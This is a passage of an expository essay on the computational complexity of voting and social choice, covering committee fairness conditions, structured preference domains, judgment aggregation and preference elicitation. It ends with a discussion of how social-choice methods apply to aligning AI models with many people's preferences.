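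Keeping the committee small helps less. There are 161,700 possible committees of three from 100 alternatives, 75 million of five and 1.7 × 10^13 of ten. Checking them all takes polynomial time for each fixed committee size, but the exponent grows with the size.

Like Young's rule, these rules are hard only when voters and alternatives are both numerous, but a national election isn't necessarily harder than a local one. Under Chamberlin-Courant, a committee's quality is the share of voters it represents, which a random sample can estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 171,000 randomly sampled ballots are enough to estimate the shares for all 1.7 × 10^13 committees to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the population. Searching for the best committee is still hard, but a larger population doesn't make the search longer.

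A greedy method can also find a committee quickly, though not always the best one. It repeatedly adds the alternative approved by the most voters who are not yet represented, and the resulting committee always represents at least 63% as many voters as the best one. With 171,000 ballots, 100 alternatives and ten places, this takes about 0.2 seconds.

Sampling in this way does not work for minimax, because the result depends on the worst-off voter. A random sample of 171,000 from a population of 100 million would leave out any particular voter 99.8% of the time, so someone has to read every ballot. A computer can then discard duplicates, because it doesn't matter how many people cast the same ballot.

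### Fairness to every group

A committee can score well overall and still neglect a group that is large enough to deserve a place. Several fairness conditions rule this out by setting a requirement for every possible group of voters. One hundred voters form about 10^30 groups, so checking them one by one is infeasible.

When n voters fill k places, a group of n/k voters is large enough to deserve one place, and a group of ℓn/k voters deserves ℓ places. A committee is in the **core** if no group of at least ℓn/k voters can fill its ℓ places with alternatives such that everyone in the group approves more of those ℓ than of the committee's members.

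**Extended justified representation**, which Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced in 2015, protects only groups whose members approve some of the same alternatives. When n voters elect a committee of k members, any group of at least ℓn/k voters who all approve the same ℓ alternatives must include a voter who approves at least ℓ committee members. **Justified representation** requires this only for ℓ = 1.

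In the example with two places, a group of 50 voters deserves one place. The committee of e and f fails even the weakest condition, because 70 voters agree on candidate a but have no representative on it. The committees chosen by Chamberlin-Courant and proportional approval voting satisfy all three conditions.

Justified representation is easy to check. For each alternative, the check counts the voters who approve it but have no approved member on the committee. If any count reaches n/k, the number of voters divided by the committee size, those voters are a neglected group. If none does, no such group exists. With 100 alternatives, this takes at most 100 counts, however many voters there are.

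For extended justified representation, the same approach has to consider every set of ℓ alternatives. With 100 alternatives, there are 75 million sets of five and 1.7 × 10^13 sets of ten. Aziz and colleagues proved that checking the condition is coNP-complete, as is checking that a proposed Kemeny ranking is the best one. Checking the core involves a similar search, but it is more complicated because the members of a group don't have to agree on the same alternatives. Both checks are manageable when there are few alternatives, because a computer can try every set of alternatives and count the voters who would object.

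In 2023, Markus Brill and Dominik Peters proposed a condition called EJR+ that can be checked without the search. A committee violates it if, for some ℓ up to k, at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same alternative outside the committee and each approves fewer than ℓ committee members. To check this, a computer counts such voters for each outside alternative and each ℓ. With 100 alternatives and ten places, that takes 900 counts.

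EJR+ is stronger than extended justified representation, even though it is easier to check. Suppose the voters in a large enough group all approve the same ℓ alternatives. If all ℓ are on the committee, every voter in the group approves at least ℓ committee members. If one of them is not, EJR+ applies to that alternative and guarantees that some voter in the group approves at least ℓ committee members.

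A fair committee is also easy to find. Start with any committee and look for a violation of EJR+. Adding the alternative that the neglected group wants raises the proportional approval score by at least n/k, because each of at least ℓn/k voters contributes at least 1/ℓ. The committee now has one member too many, and removing the least valuable one lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1). Each swap therefore gains at least n/(k(k + 1)) points. The score can never exceed n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), so the number of swaps is at most

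k(k + 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k).

For ten places that is 322 swaps, regardless of the number of voters. With 100 million voters and 100 alternatives, two passes through the ballots for each swap would take less than two hours in total. Aziz and colleagues published a similar local search in 2018. The search may not find the highest-scoring committee, which is NP-hard to find, but the committee it returns protects every group in the sense of EJR+.

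### Infinitely many voters

One result does seem to show that a large enough population makes collective choice impossible to compute. It builds on Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, which concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of at least three alternatives into a ranking for society. Arrow asked for three things:

- If everyone prefers x to y, so does society (unanimity).
- Society's preference between x and y depends only on how voters compare those two (independence).
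- No single voter's preferences always prevail (nondictatorship).

With finitely many voters, no rule satisfies all three. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rule does if there are infinitely many voters.

Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, asked whether a computer could carry out such a rule. The voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, so the input cannot be a list of their ballots. It is instead a program that determines whether any given voter prefers x to y. Mihara proved that if a rule satisfies unanimity and independence, and for each pair of alternatives some algorithm can work out society's preference from such programs, then the rule is a dictatorship. A computer therefore cannot carry out Fishburn's way out of Arrow's theorem. Mihara (1999) showed that it could with an "oracle", a hypothetical device that solves problems no algorithm can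 solve.

An infinite electorate has plausible interpretations. Mihara's examples include future generations and a finite group of experts who state their preferences separately for each of infinitely many possible circumstances.

But the theorem has very little bearing on large finite populations, because it concerns whether any algorithm exists, not how long one takes. As Mihara points out, if the numbers of voters and alternatives are fixed and finite, every rule is computable because someone could in principle write out a table with the outcome for each profile. Thirteen voters and three alternatives would need a table with 13 billion rows, and a hundred voters would need one with more than 10^77. Computing Borda doesn't require such a table, since adding up the points takes a fraction of a second. Arrow's theorem applies equally to two people and to eight billion, and the obstacle in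 both cases is that the three conditions contradict each other.

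## Alternatives too numerous to list

No computer can carry out Fishburn's rule for infinitely many voters, but a computer can often find the best of infinitely many alternatives. Most of the running times given so far assume that each ballot covers every alternative, so the input is at least as long as the list of alternatives. With a billion alternatives, people need a shorter way to describe them, such as positions on a line or answers to thirty yes-or-no questions. The difficulty then depends on the length of that description and on how preferences vary from one alternative to another.

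### Alternatives on a line

Suppose five voters are choosing a town's tax rate, and their favourites are 10%, 18%, 25%, 30% and 45%. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The median, 25%, beats every other rate in a majority vote. The voters at 10%, 18% and 25% prefer it to any higher rate, and those at 25%, 30% and 45% prefer it to any lower one.

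There are infinitely many possible rates, but this doesn't affect the running time, because each voter reports only one number and finding the median of n numbers takes time proportional to n. The median can also be estimated from a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random voters give 95% confidence that the sample's median lies between the 49th and 51st percentiles of the population's favourites.

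With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles. Any group of alternatives still lies on the line, so one member beats all the others, and the group can't form a cycle, in which every member would lose to another. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out that the Kemeny ranking is then the majority order, which a computer can find by sorting. Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2015) proved in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* that several NP-hard bribery problems, including those for Kemeny's rule, also become solvable in polynomial time under single-peaked preferences.

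Young's rule shows how the search disappears. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer p's left-hand neighbour to p. Anyone who prefers an alternative further left to p also prefers the neighbour to p, so if p ties with its neighbour, it at least ties with everything on that side. Deleting 20 of the 60 voters produces a tie of 40 to 40. It causes no trouble on the right, because nobody prefers both neighbours to p. So p needs exactly 20 deletions, and nobody has to try combinations of ballots. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) gives direct methods of this kind for both Dodgson and Young scores. (It defines the Young score as the number of ballots left after the deletions, which is 80 here.)

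A computer may first have to work out the order of the alternatives along the line. It can do this in polynomial time from complete rankings, even if they contain ties. If voters have compared only some of the alternatives, deciding whether a suitable order exists is NP-complete, according to *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*.

The Kemeny problem becomes hard again if the line is replaced with a branching shape. If we add to any election one alternative that every voter ranks first, the preferences become single-peaked on a star, with the new alternative at the centre and each of the others at the end of its own branch. The new alternative clearly wins, but ranking the others is still the original Kemeny problem.

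### Two dimensions

Describing political positions often takes at least two dimensions, such as economic and social policy. In the two-dimensional Euclidean model, voters and alternatives are points in a plane, and each voter prefers whichever alternative is nearer. Escoffier and colleagues proved that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard in this model. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) notes that it stays hard even if the computer is given all the coordinates. Voters in a plane can produce any pattern of majority margins, provided the margins are all even or all odd. McGarvey's construction therefore has a counterpart in the plane, and Slater's rule is hard there too.

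This is surprising, because a plane allows very few different ballots. For each pair of alternatives, the line halfway between them separates the voters who prefer one from the voters who prefer the other. Twenty alternatives give 190 such lines, which divide the plane into at most 18,146 regions. All voters in a region have the same ranking, so at most 18,146 of the 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings can appear on ballots.

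The best consensus ranking may not be one that a voter in the plane could hold, which is why the problem can still be hard. If officials accept only rankings that such a voter could hold, a computer can score all 18,146 in about 3.4 million steps. *Computing Kemeny Rankings* proves that this restriction at most doubles the total distance to the ballots, since every ballot is itself such a ranking and the best ballot is always within a factor of two of the optimum. In the paper's experiments, the restricted and unrestricted rankings were the same in most small elections.

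This shortcut becomes less useful as dimensions are added. In d dimensions, the number of possible ballots is at most about m^(2d). For twenty alternatives and ten dimensions, that bound is about 10^26, which is more than the number of possible rankings.

The shortcut also requires the coordinates. *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2022) reports that checking whether preferences fit the Euclidean model takes polynomial time in one dimension but is beyond NP in any fixed number of dimensions above one. Small elections can fit by accident, since any profile with two voters fits in a plane, as does any profile with three voters and up to seven alternatives.

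### Many separate issues

Thirty yes-or-no issues have 2^30 possible outcomes, or about 1.07 billion. No voter could rank them all, but voters don't need to if their preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's preference on each issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out. Each voter then answers thirty questions, and thirty majority votes produce an outcome. Counting the answers of 100 million voters takes 3 billion additions, or three seconds at a billion additions a second. Each further issue doubles the number of outcomes but adds only one majority vote.

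Voting on each project separately doesn't always give a good outcome. Suppose three neighbours each propose a project that is worth 3 to its proposer and costs each of the other two 1. The preferences are separable, and every project loses by two votes to one. But if all three projects went ahead, each neighbour would gain 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so they would all be better off. The votes record who is in favour but not how strongly. If the neighbours reported their gains and losses honestly, a computer could add them up for each project as easily as it could count votes. Each total would be +1, so all three projects would be approved.

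### Issues that depend on one another

Suppose a town votes on a pool, a library and a tram. Each of three voters wants a different pair of projects, and all three think building everything would be the worst outcome because it would bankrupt the town.

| | Pool | Library | Tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1's favourite** | yes | yes | no |
| **Voter 2's favourite** | yes | no | yes |
| **Voter 3's favourite** | no | yes | yes |
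| **Majority on each issue** | yes | yes | yes |

If everyone votes for the projects in their favourite pair, each project passes by two votes to one, and the town gets the outcome that everyone ranks last.

Voting on one issue at a time avoids this. If the pool and then the library pass, all three voters will oppose the tram. But the order matters. The town gets voter 1's favourite in this order, but would have got voter 3's if the pool had come last. Voters also have to guess in the early votes, since voter 3's opinion of the library depends on whether the tram will be built.

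Voters don't have to guess if the issues can be ordered so that every voter's preference on each issue depends only on earlier results, a condition Jérôme Lang and Lirong Xia studied. The town can then settle thirty issues in thirty rounds of voting, with each voter answering one question per round. To collect all the answers in advance, it would have to ask about every possible combination of earlier results, and the thirtieth question alone would have 2^29 versions, or about 537 million. But if each issue depended on at most two earlier ones, each voter would give at most 120 answers in total.

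Without such an order, the problem can be hard even when ballots are very short. Suppose each voter cares about only two issues and wants exactly one of them to pass, and the town wants to satisfy as many voters as possible. This is MAX CUT, with issues as points and voters as the links between them, so it is NP-hard.

This problem is hard only when there are many voters and many issues. Thirty issues form 435 pairs, so after counting how many voters care about each pair, a computer can score all 1.07 billion outcomes in about eight minutes, regardless of the number of voters. Sixty issues would take about 65,000 years. The problem is also easy with few voters, because ten voters who each mention two issues can mention at most twenty issues in total.

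Other ways of describing preferences make it hard to compare two outcomes even for a single voter, before any votes are aggregated. A voter might submit statements such as "if there is a pool, I prefer no library, other things being equal". One outcome is better than another if a chain of such statements leads from the worse to the better by changing one issue at a time, but the chain can be exponentially long. Judy Goldsmith and colleagues proved in 2008 that deciding whether such a chain exists is PSPACE-complete in general, which researchers believe is harder than NP-complete.

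Limiting the dependencies between issues can make the problem tractable again. One example is the method of equal shares, a rule designed to give groups of voters proportional influence. Its version for conditional preferences is NP-hard to compute, even if all voters have the same pattern of dependencies, but takes polynomial time if each issue also depends on only a limited number of others.

### Judgments that must be consistent

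Issues can also be linked by logic, so that some combinations of answers contradict themselves. Judgment aggregation is the study of how groups can answer such questions together. Suppose three judges disagree about a town's finances:

| | Revenue will fall | The town must cut spending | If revenue falls, the town must cut spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Judge 2** | yes | no | no |
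| **Judge 3** | no | no | yes |
| **Majority** | yes | no | yes |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. A version of Kemeny's rule selects the consistent set of answers with the fewest total disagreements with the judges. Each judge's answers differ from those of the other two judges in four places in total. The only other consistent set (no, yes, yes) has five disagreements, so the three judges' sets tie. Kemeny's voting rule is the special case in which each issue asks whether one alternative should rank above another, and consistency means having no cycles.

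De Haan shows in *Parameterized Complexity Results for the Kemeny Rule in Judgment Aggregation* that how hard this rule is to compute depends on how the logic is written down. In one version, the issues are yes-or-no questions and a single formula, called the constraint, defines which combinations of answers are allowed. The problem is then fixed-parameter tractable in the number of issues. With thirty issues, a computer can count the answers to each issue and then check all 1.07 billion combinations in about half a minute, whether there are three judges or 100 million.

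A short constraint also makes the problem easy, because a majority vote can settle every issue that the constraint doesn't mention. Ten thousand issues have about 10^3010 outcomes, but if the constraint mentions twenty of them, the computer has to search only about a million combinations.

The problem is also easier when the judges nearly agree. If no two of them differ on more than h issues, the best answers differ from some judge's on at most h. With 100 issues and h = 4, that leaves about 4.1 million combinations to check for each judge. But the exponent in the running time grows with h, and de Haan gives evidence that this is unavoidable even with three judges.

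The rule can be hard to compute even with few judges. With two, either judge's answers are already a best compromise, but with three the problem is as hard as any solvable with parallel access to NP. De Haan's proof uses a logical formula whose variables are all issues, and all three judges answer yes to all of them. Each judge also says yes to a long list of extra issues that the other two reject. The constraint allows a set of answers if it accepts one of these lists in full or makes the formula true. Accepting a list that two judges reject causes many disagreements, so the best compromise rejects all three lists. It must then make the formula true with as many yes answers as possible, and finding such answers is hard. The difficulty comes from the constraint, since the judges agree on all the formula's variables.

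In the other version, the issues can be long formulas. Having few issues then doesn't make the problem easy, because even checking whether a set of answers is consistent is NP-complete. De Haan proves that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the number of issues, the length of their formulas and the length of the constraint are all small.

### Continuous spaces

Optimising over infinitely many alternatives, such as the ways to divide a public budget, can be easy if the set of alternatives is convex and voters' utilities are concave. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Budgets with the same total form a convex set, because mixing two of them leaves the total unchanged. A voter's utility is concave if a mixture of two options is always worth at least the corresponding average of their values, as when extra spending on a service brings diminishing returns.

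A sum of concave utilities is also concave, so a budget that is at least as good as every nearby budget is at least as good as all the others. A computer can therefore search for the best budget by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving to a better one nearby.

A computer can sometimes calculate the best alternative directly. If each voter's utility falls with the squared distance from that voter's ideal point, total utility is highest at the average of the ideal points. For 100 million voters and 1,000 dimensions, finding that average takes about 10^11 additions, or 100 seconds at a billion additions per second.

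In other cases, the computer can pick a voter at random, move a short distance in the direction that raises that voter's utility fastest, and return to the nearest permitted point if it has left the set. Let R be the distance from the starting point to the best one, and suppose no voter's utility changes by more than L per unit of distance. With a suitable step length, the average of the points visited in T steps falls short of the best possible average utility by at most RL/√T in expectation. Getting within 1% of RL takes 10,000 steps, and neither the number of voters nor the number of alternatives appears in the bound. More dimensions make each step longer but don't increase the number of steps. (The method does require utilities on a common scale and an easy way to find the nearest permitted point.)

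Majority rule is harder in the same space. A majority equilibrium is a point that no other point beats in a majority vote. On a line, the median voter's ideal point is an equilibrium. In a plane, there is no equilibrium when three voters' ideal points form a triangle. John Bartholdi, Lakshmi Narasimhan and Craig Tovey proved in 1991 that deciding whether a given point can be beaten is NP-complete when the number of dimensions is unbounded. They suggested that a status quo might survive only because nobody could work out which proposal would beat it.

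A small enough move from the status quo helps a voter if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the arrow from there to that voter's ideal point. A challenger therefore needs a direction that helps more than half the voters. In two dimensions, a computer can look for one by sorting the arrows by angle and sweeping around the circle, which takes about 20 million steps for a million voters. Known methods for d dimensions take roughly n^(d − 1) steps for n voters, so with a million voters each extra dimension multiplies the number of steps by about a million.

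The problem is easy when there are few voters, whatever the number of dimensions. Eleven voters can form only 462 majorities of six, and a computer can quickly check, for each one, whether some direction helps all its members. As with Young's rule, the problem is hard only when two numbers are both large, in this case the number of voters and the number of dimensions.

### Aligning a model with a linear programme

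Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues apply convexity to AI systems in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026). They consider a model that answers each query by choosing between two given replies, possibly at random. With 1,000 queries, there are about 10^301 ways to choose one reply for each. They assume that k numerical features describe each reply and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these features, with different weights for different people.

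The effect of the model's choices on everyone can then be summarised by k numbers, which the paper calls the model's impact. For each query, the second reply's features are subtracted from the first's, and the difference is multiplied by p − ½, where p is the probability that the model chooses the first reply. The impact is the average of these products over all queries. A person's gain compared with a model that flips coins is the sum of the k numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

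To maximise total utility, the designer averages everyone's weights and has the model choose the reply with the higher average score for each query. For 100 million people, 15 features and 1,000 queries, this takes about 1.5 billion steps, nearly all of them to average the weights. Because utilities are linear, the queries are separable, like the neighbours' projects, so the designer doesn't have to search the 10^301 combinations.

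The best total can leave some people worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben value the first reply over the second as follows:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | +3 | −4 |
| **Ben** | −1 | +3 |
| **Total** | +2 | −1 |

Giving the first reply to query 1 and the second reply to query 2 produces the best total, but Ben loses both times. The designer can add a floor requiring that nobody does worse than under coin flips. The best model that satisfies this floor still gives the first reply to query 1, but gives the first reply to query 2 with probability 2/3. Ben then breaks even and Ana still gains.

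Finding such a model means solving a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. The programme has one variable for each query and one floor for each person, and computers can solve it in polynomial time. If the model could not randomise and always had to give the same reply to the same query, the problem would be NP-hard even with two people and one floor, because it would include the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit.

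The possible impacts form a polytope (a shape with flat sides) that is the sum of one line segment per query. With 1,000 queries and 15 features, 15,000 numbers describe the segments, but the polytope could have about 2 × 10^31 corners. The linear programme works directly with the segments, so it never has to list the corners.

The description still grows with the number of queries, and the designer has to know which queries the model will face and how often. Users can type almost anything, so the designer has to use a sample of queries instead of the full list. Someone also has to supply the two replies to each query, so the result doesn't cover how to find good replies.

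Individual floors also make the number of people matter again, because a population of 100 million adds 100 million inequalities. With 15 features, at most 15 of those floors are needed to determine the best achievable total, but finding them means checking everyone's. A random sample could easily miss the people who need protection most.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the approach on the preferences of 2,387 people over language model replies, with each reply described by 15 features. Maximising total utility left some people worse off than coin flips would have. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people's floors caused most of the loss.

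They also checked the assumption of linear utilities by adding squared terms. In a study of who should receive a kidney, this improved the prediction of people's choices from 87.8% to 89.1%. If the utilities with squared terms are the true ones, acting on the linear ones would lose only 1.1% of the achievable welfare in the kidney study and 4.0% for the language model replies. But both versions use the same underlying features, so the comparison cannot show whether those features leave out something people care about.

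## Asking people what they prefer

Before a designer can average people's weights, people have to reveal them, which takes time. A computer can make a billion comparisons in a second, while a person might need ten seconds to read two replies and pick the better one. The time people spend answering is therefore counted separately from computing time, since a method that computes its result instantly can still require more answers than people can reasonably give.

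The amount of information voters must report is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten alternatives have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and 22 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them, because 2^22 is about 4.2 million. In general, a full ranking of m alternatives carries log₂(m!) bits.

| Alternatives | Bits in a full ranking | Time at ten seconds per bit |
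|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 24 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 million | 6 years |

The number of voters doesn't affect these times. Twice as many voters give twice as many answers in total, but they can all answer at once, and each ballot gets longer only when there are more alternatives.

### How many answers a voting rule needs

Many rules can find the winner without full rankings. In *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) worked out how many bits n voters must send in the worst case. The bounds below omit constant factors, and the last column gives the approximate number of bits per voter for a simple procedure.

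| Rule | Enough bits | Any procedure needs at least | Bits per voter with 1,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | n log m | n log m | 10 |
| Single transferable vote | n (log m)² | n log m | 70 |
| Approval | nm | nm | 1,000 |
| Finding a Condorcet winner | nm | nm | 2,000 |
| Maximin | nm log m | nm | 8,530 |
| Borda, Copeland, Ranked Pairs | nm log m | nm log m | 8,530 |

Under single transferable vote, voters start by naming only their first choice. After each elimination, only the voters whose choice was just eliminated name another. With 1,000 alternatives left, the one with the fewest votes has at most a thousandth of them, so at most a thousandth of the voters have to answer again. With 999 left, it is at most 1/999, and so on. These fractions add up to about six, so the average voter names at most about seven alternatives.

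Officials can look for a Condorcet winner by holding a series of pairwise votes in which the loser drops out. With 1,000 alternatives, one remains after 999 votes, and no other can be a Condorcet winner because each has lost a vote. At most 998 further votes check the remaining alternative against those it hasn't faced, so each voter gives fewer than 2,000 one-bit answers.

Borda needs roughly the whole ranking, however the questions are chosen. Suppose two profiles lead to exactly the same exchange of messages. Each voter's messages depend only on that voter's ballot and the messages so far, so if some voters swapped their ballots for the ones in the other profile, the messages and the announced winner would stay the same. If the mixed profile has a different winner, the announced result is wrong. A correct procedure therefore needs a different exchange for every profile in any collection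 where mixing any two profiles can change the winner. For Borda, Conitzer and Sandholm found such a collection so large that telling its members apart takes on the order of nm log m bits.

All these bounds are proportional to n because the procedure has to be right for every profile, including the closest races. Sampling voters usually removes this dependence on n, but each sampled voter still has to report just as much about their preferences.

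Bits also leave out the effort of looking through the alternatives, since naming a favourite among a million takes only 20 bits.

### Ballots with most places empty

Public consultations already work with very incomplete ballots. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a language model should follow, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on other people's statements.

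A table with a row for each person and a column for each statement would have about 1.13 million cells, so the votes filled about 3.4% of it. That is about 38 votes per person and 34 per statement. Moderators removed some statements, such as duplicates, so the share was probably higher among the rest. With votes from 34 randomly chosen people, the estimated support for a statement is typically off by about 9 percentage points. That is accurate enough to separate popular statements from unpopular ones, but not to rank the popular ones reliably.

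Such a table contains very little information about which statements the same people support. If each participant had voted on 38 random statements, only about one person would have voted on both statements in any given pair. But to check a shortlist for justified representation, officials have to know whether the same person approves a statement outside the shortlist and rejects everything on it.

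Suppose there are 1,000 statements, each person judges 20 chosen at random, and the shortlist has ten. With 100,000 people, each statement gets about 2,000 votes, plenty to measure its support. But the chance that a given person has judged all ten statements on the shortlist and one particular statement outside it is about 7 in 10^21.

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2023) proved in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that methods that fix their questions in advance are impractical for this reason. Their alternative uses earlier votes to choose what to show the next participants, and they proved that it achieves fair representation even when each person votes on a small fraction of the statements. For example, each newcomer could judge the ten statements on the current shortlist and ten others. Covering the 990 statements outside the shortlist once would then take 99 people, and getting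 1,000 votes on each would take 99,000. Doubling the number of statements roughly doubles the number of people needed for a round of checking, but each person still answers only 20 questions. Only a large population can supply enough answers.

### One comparison per person

People need to answer even fewer questions if the alternatives have a known structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, that d numerical features describe each reply and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. It scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. For example, if the two features are detail and warmth, reply A might score 2 for detail and 1 for warmth, and reply B might score 1 for detail and 2 for warmth.

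| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clara** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| **David** | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| **Average** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The average weights give the average utility of every possible reply, including replies that nobody has judged, so a designer needs to learn only d numbers. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough:

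1. Choose a random direction, which is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1.
2. Produce two replies whose features differ in that direction, and ask a new person which one is better.
3. If the person prefers the first reply, record the direction. Otherwise, record zeros.
4. After asking everyone, average the records and divide by a constant, which is about 0.4/√d when d is large.

Clara prefers the first reply if the direction is closer to her weights than to their opposite. If she answered this question for every direction, the recorded directions would fill the half of the space centred on her weights. They would be symmetric about her weights, so their sideways parts would cancel and their average would be a multiple of her weights. This multiple is the same for everyone, so averaging many people's answers gives that multiple of the population's average weights, without revealing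 any one person's weights.

The number of people needed is proportional to d/ε², where ε is the allowed error in the average weights, and to log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. The constant factors are small. On average, half of the records are zeros, and the others each have length at most √(2πd) after the division in step 4. The typical error with T people is therefore at most √(πd/T).

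| Features | People for a typical error of 0.1 | People for a typical error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 1,000 | 314,000 | 31 million |

These figures don't depend on the size of the population or the number of alternatives. In the earlier sampling calculations the sample had to grow with log m, but here we only have to estimate d average weights. If those weights are off by ε, the estimated utility of any reply is off by at most ε times the length of its feature list, whether there are ten replies or 10^470.

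Additional voters help because each one provides new information. A single answer provides almost none, but quadrupling the number of people halves the error. The extra computing is negligible. With 1,000 features and 31 million people, adding up the records takes about half a minute at a billion additions per second.

Disagreement makes the task harder. If people's weights point in nearly opposite directions, they almost cancel, and the length of their average is close to zero. An error of 0.1 only slightly changes the direction of an average of length 0.7, but it could reverse the direction of one of length 0.05.

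### A second question to measure disagreement

Maximising average utility can leave some people badly off, so a designer may also want to know how widely utilities vary. But the designer can't learn this from one comparison per person.

Suppose half of a population wants replies as formal as possible and the other half wants them as informal as possible, while nobody cares about length. In a second population, half want long replies, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. If indifferent people toss a coin, every comparison splits each population evenly, so the designer couldn't tell the two populations apart even with one answer each from a billion people. Yet a very formal reply would please half of the first population and annoy the rest, while nobody in the second would mind.

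Asking one person two questions is enough to tell the two populations apart. In both questions, one reply is much more formal than the other. The more formal reply is slightly longer in the first question and slightly shorter in the second. Everyone in the first population gives the same answer to both questions, and everyone in the second gives opposite answers.

Ge and colleagues generalise this by asking each person about two random directions and recording the products of the directions' entries whenever the person prefers the first reply both times. Averaging these products gives the average product of every pair of weights, from which the designer can calculate the spread of utilities for any reply. The number of people needed is again about d/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. But the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and taking a square root magnifies small errors.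 If the aim is to maximise average utility minus a penalty for the standard deviation, the proved error bound shrinks only with √ε, so halving it takes 16 times as many people instead of four.

In principle, two comparisons per person are enough to reveal the complete distribution of preferences, but the proved bounds on sample size quickly become impractically large. For example, average products of three weights show whether the distribution is lopsided. To estimate them with 15 features, ignoring other factors, the bound is 15², or 225, if each person answers three questions, and 16^11, or about 1.8 × 10^13, if each answers two. One question per person is enough in principle if people say whether they *strongly* prefer the first reply, but Ge and colleagues have no bound on the sample size this requires.

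Choosing several replies so that most people like at least one of them is harder still. The guarantee requires average products of up to 2Bd/ε weights, where d is the number of features and B is the largest possible utility. With 15 features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the products have up to 300 weights, and the bound on the number of people contains a factor of 15^150, or about 10^176. These are upper bounds, so better methods may exist. But the sample size is polynomial in the number of features only when the goal depends on products of a fixed number of weights.

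Ge and colleagues point out that developers typically don't record which person gave which answer. Without that record, the data look the same whether a thousand annotators each judge a hundred pairs or 100,000 people judge one pair each, and the designer can't measure the spread. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each annotator would fix this with almost no extra work.

### Linear utilities and freely chosen questions

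The bound doesn't depend on the number of alternatives because it assumes linear utilities, which make answers about one pair of replies informative about all the others. If replies had nothing in common, each would need its own feature, so d would equal m, and 10^470 replies would require at least that many people. If people care about something that the features leave out, collecting more answers doesn't help.

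Comparisons, like votes, don't record how strongly people feel, and Ge and colleagues scale each person's weights to the same overall size. The average therefore treats someone who cares passionately about formality and someone who barely notices it as if they felt equally strongly. How to scale the weights is a decision about fairness, which the designer has to make because no amount of data can settle it.

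The method also requires that questions can be chosen freely, so for any direction, someone must be able to produce two replies that differ in exactly that mixture of features. With 1,000 features, one reply might need to be slightly more detailed and slightly less warm than the other, and differ by a specific small amount in each of the remaining 998 features. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not solve the "engineering challenge of generation".

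A fixed set of comparisons can give a badly misleading picture. Suppose reply A scores 1 for detail and 0 for warmth, reply B scores 0 and 1, and the only available data are comparisons between the two. A wins with 51% of the votes. Two very different populations fit this result:

| | Weights of A's supporters (51%) | Weights of B's supporters (49%) | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
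|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Population 1** | 0.71 and 0.70 | 0 and 1 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| **Population 2** | 1 and 0 | 0.70 and 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

In population 1, A's supporters are almost indifferent and B is much better on average. In population 2, the reverse is true. Whichever reply a method picks, that reply has less than half of the best average utility in one of the two populations. A freely chosen question can distinguish them. If everyone compares A with a reply that scores 0 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, A gets 51% of the votes in population 1 and all of them in population 2.

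The general result is worse than this example. Ge and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, with a fixed set of comparisons and a finite electorate, no method can guarantee any constant fraction of the best average utility, even when utilities are linear. Current practice is somewhere between the two cases. Developers can choose which replies to compare, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting data as a sparse set of comparisons from a small group of evaluators. What developers learn from these comparisons has to carry over to new replies, prompts and people.

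### Reaching agreement on many objectives

A voting rule produces a decision even when people still disagree. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies a more demanding task, in which people and AI systems must exchange messages until they agree.

The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), models n agents, who can be people or AI systems, and k objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has D possible situations and a function that gives each situation a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in, and each has some private information. They send messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with high probability.

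Nayebi proves that some choices of functions and beliefs require at least on the order of

k × n² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that designers should settle on a small set of objectives.

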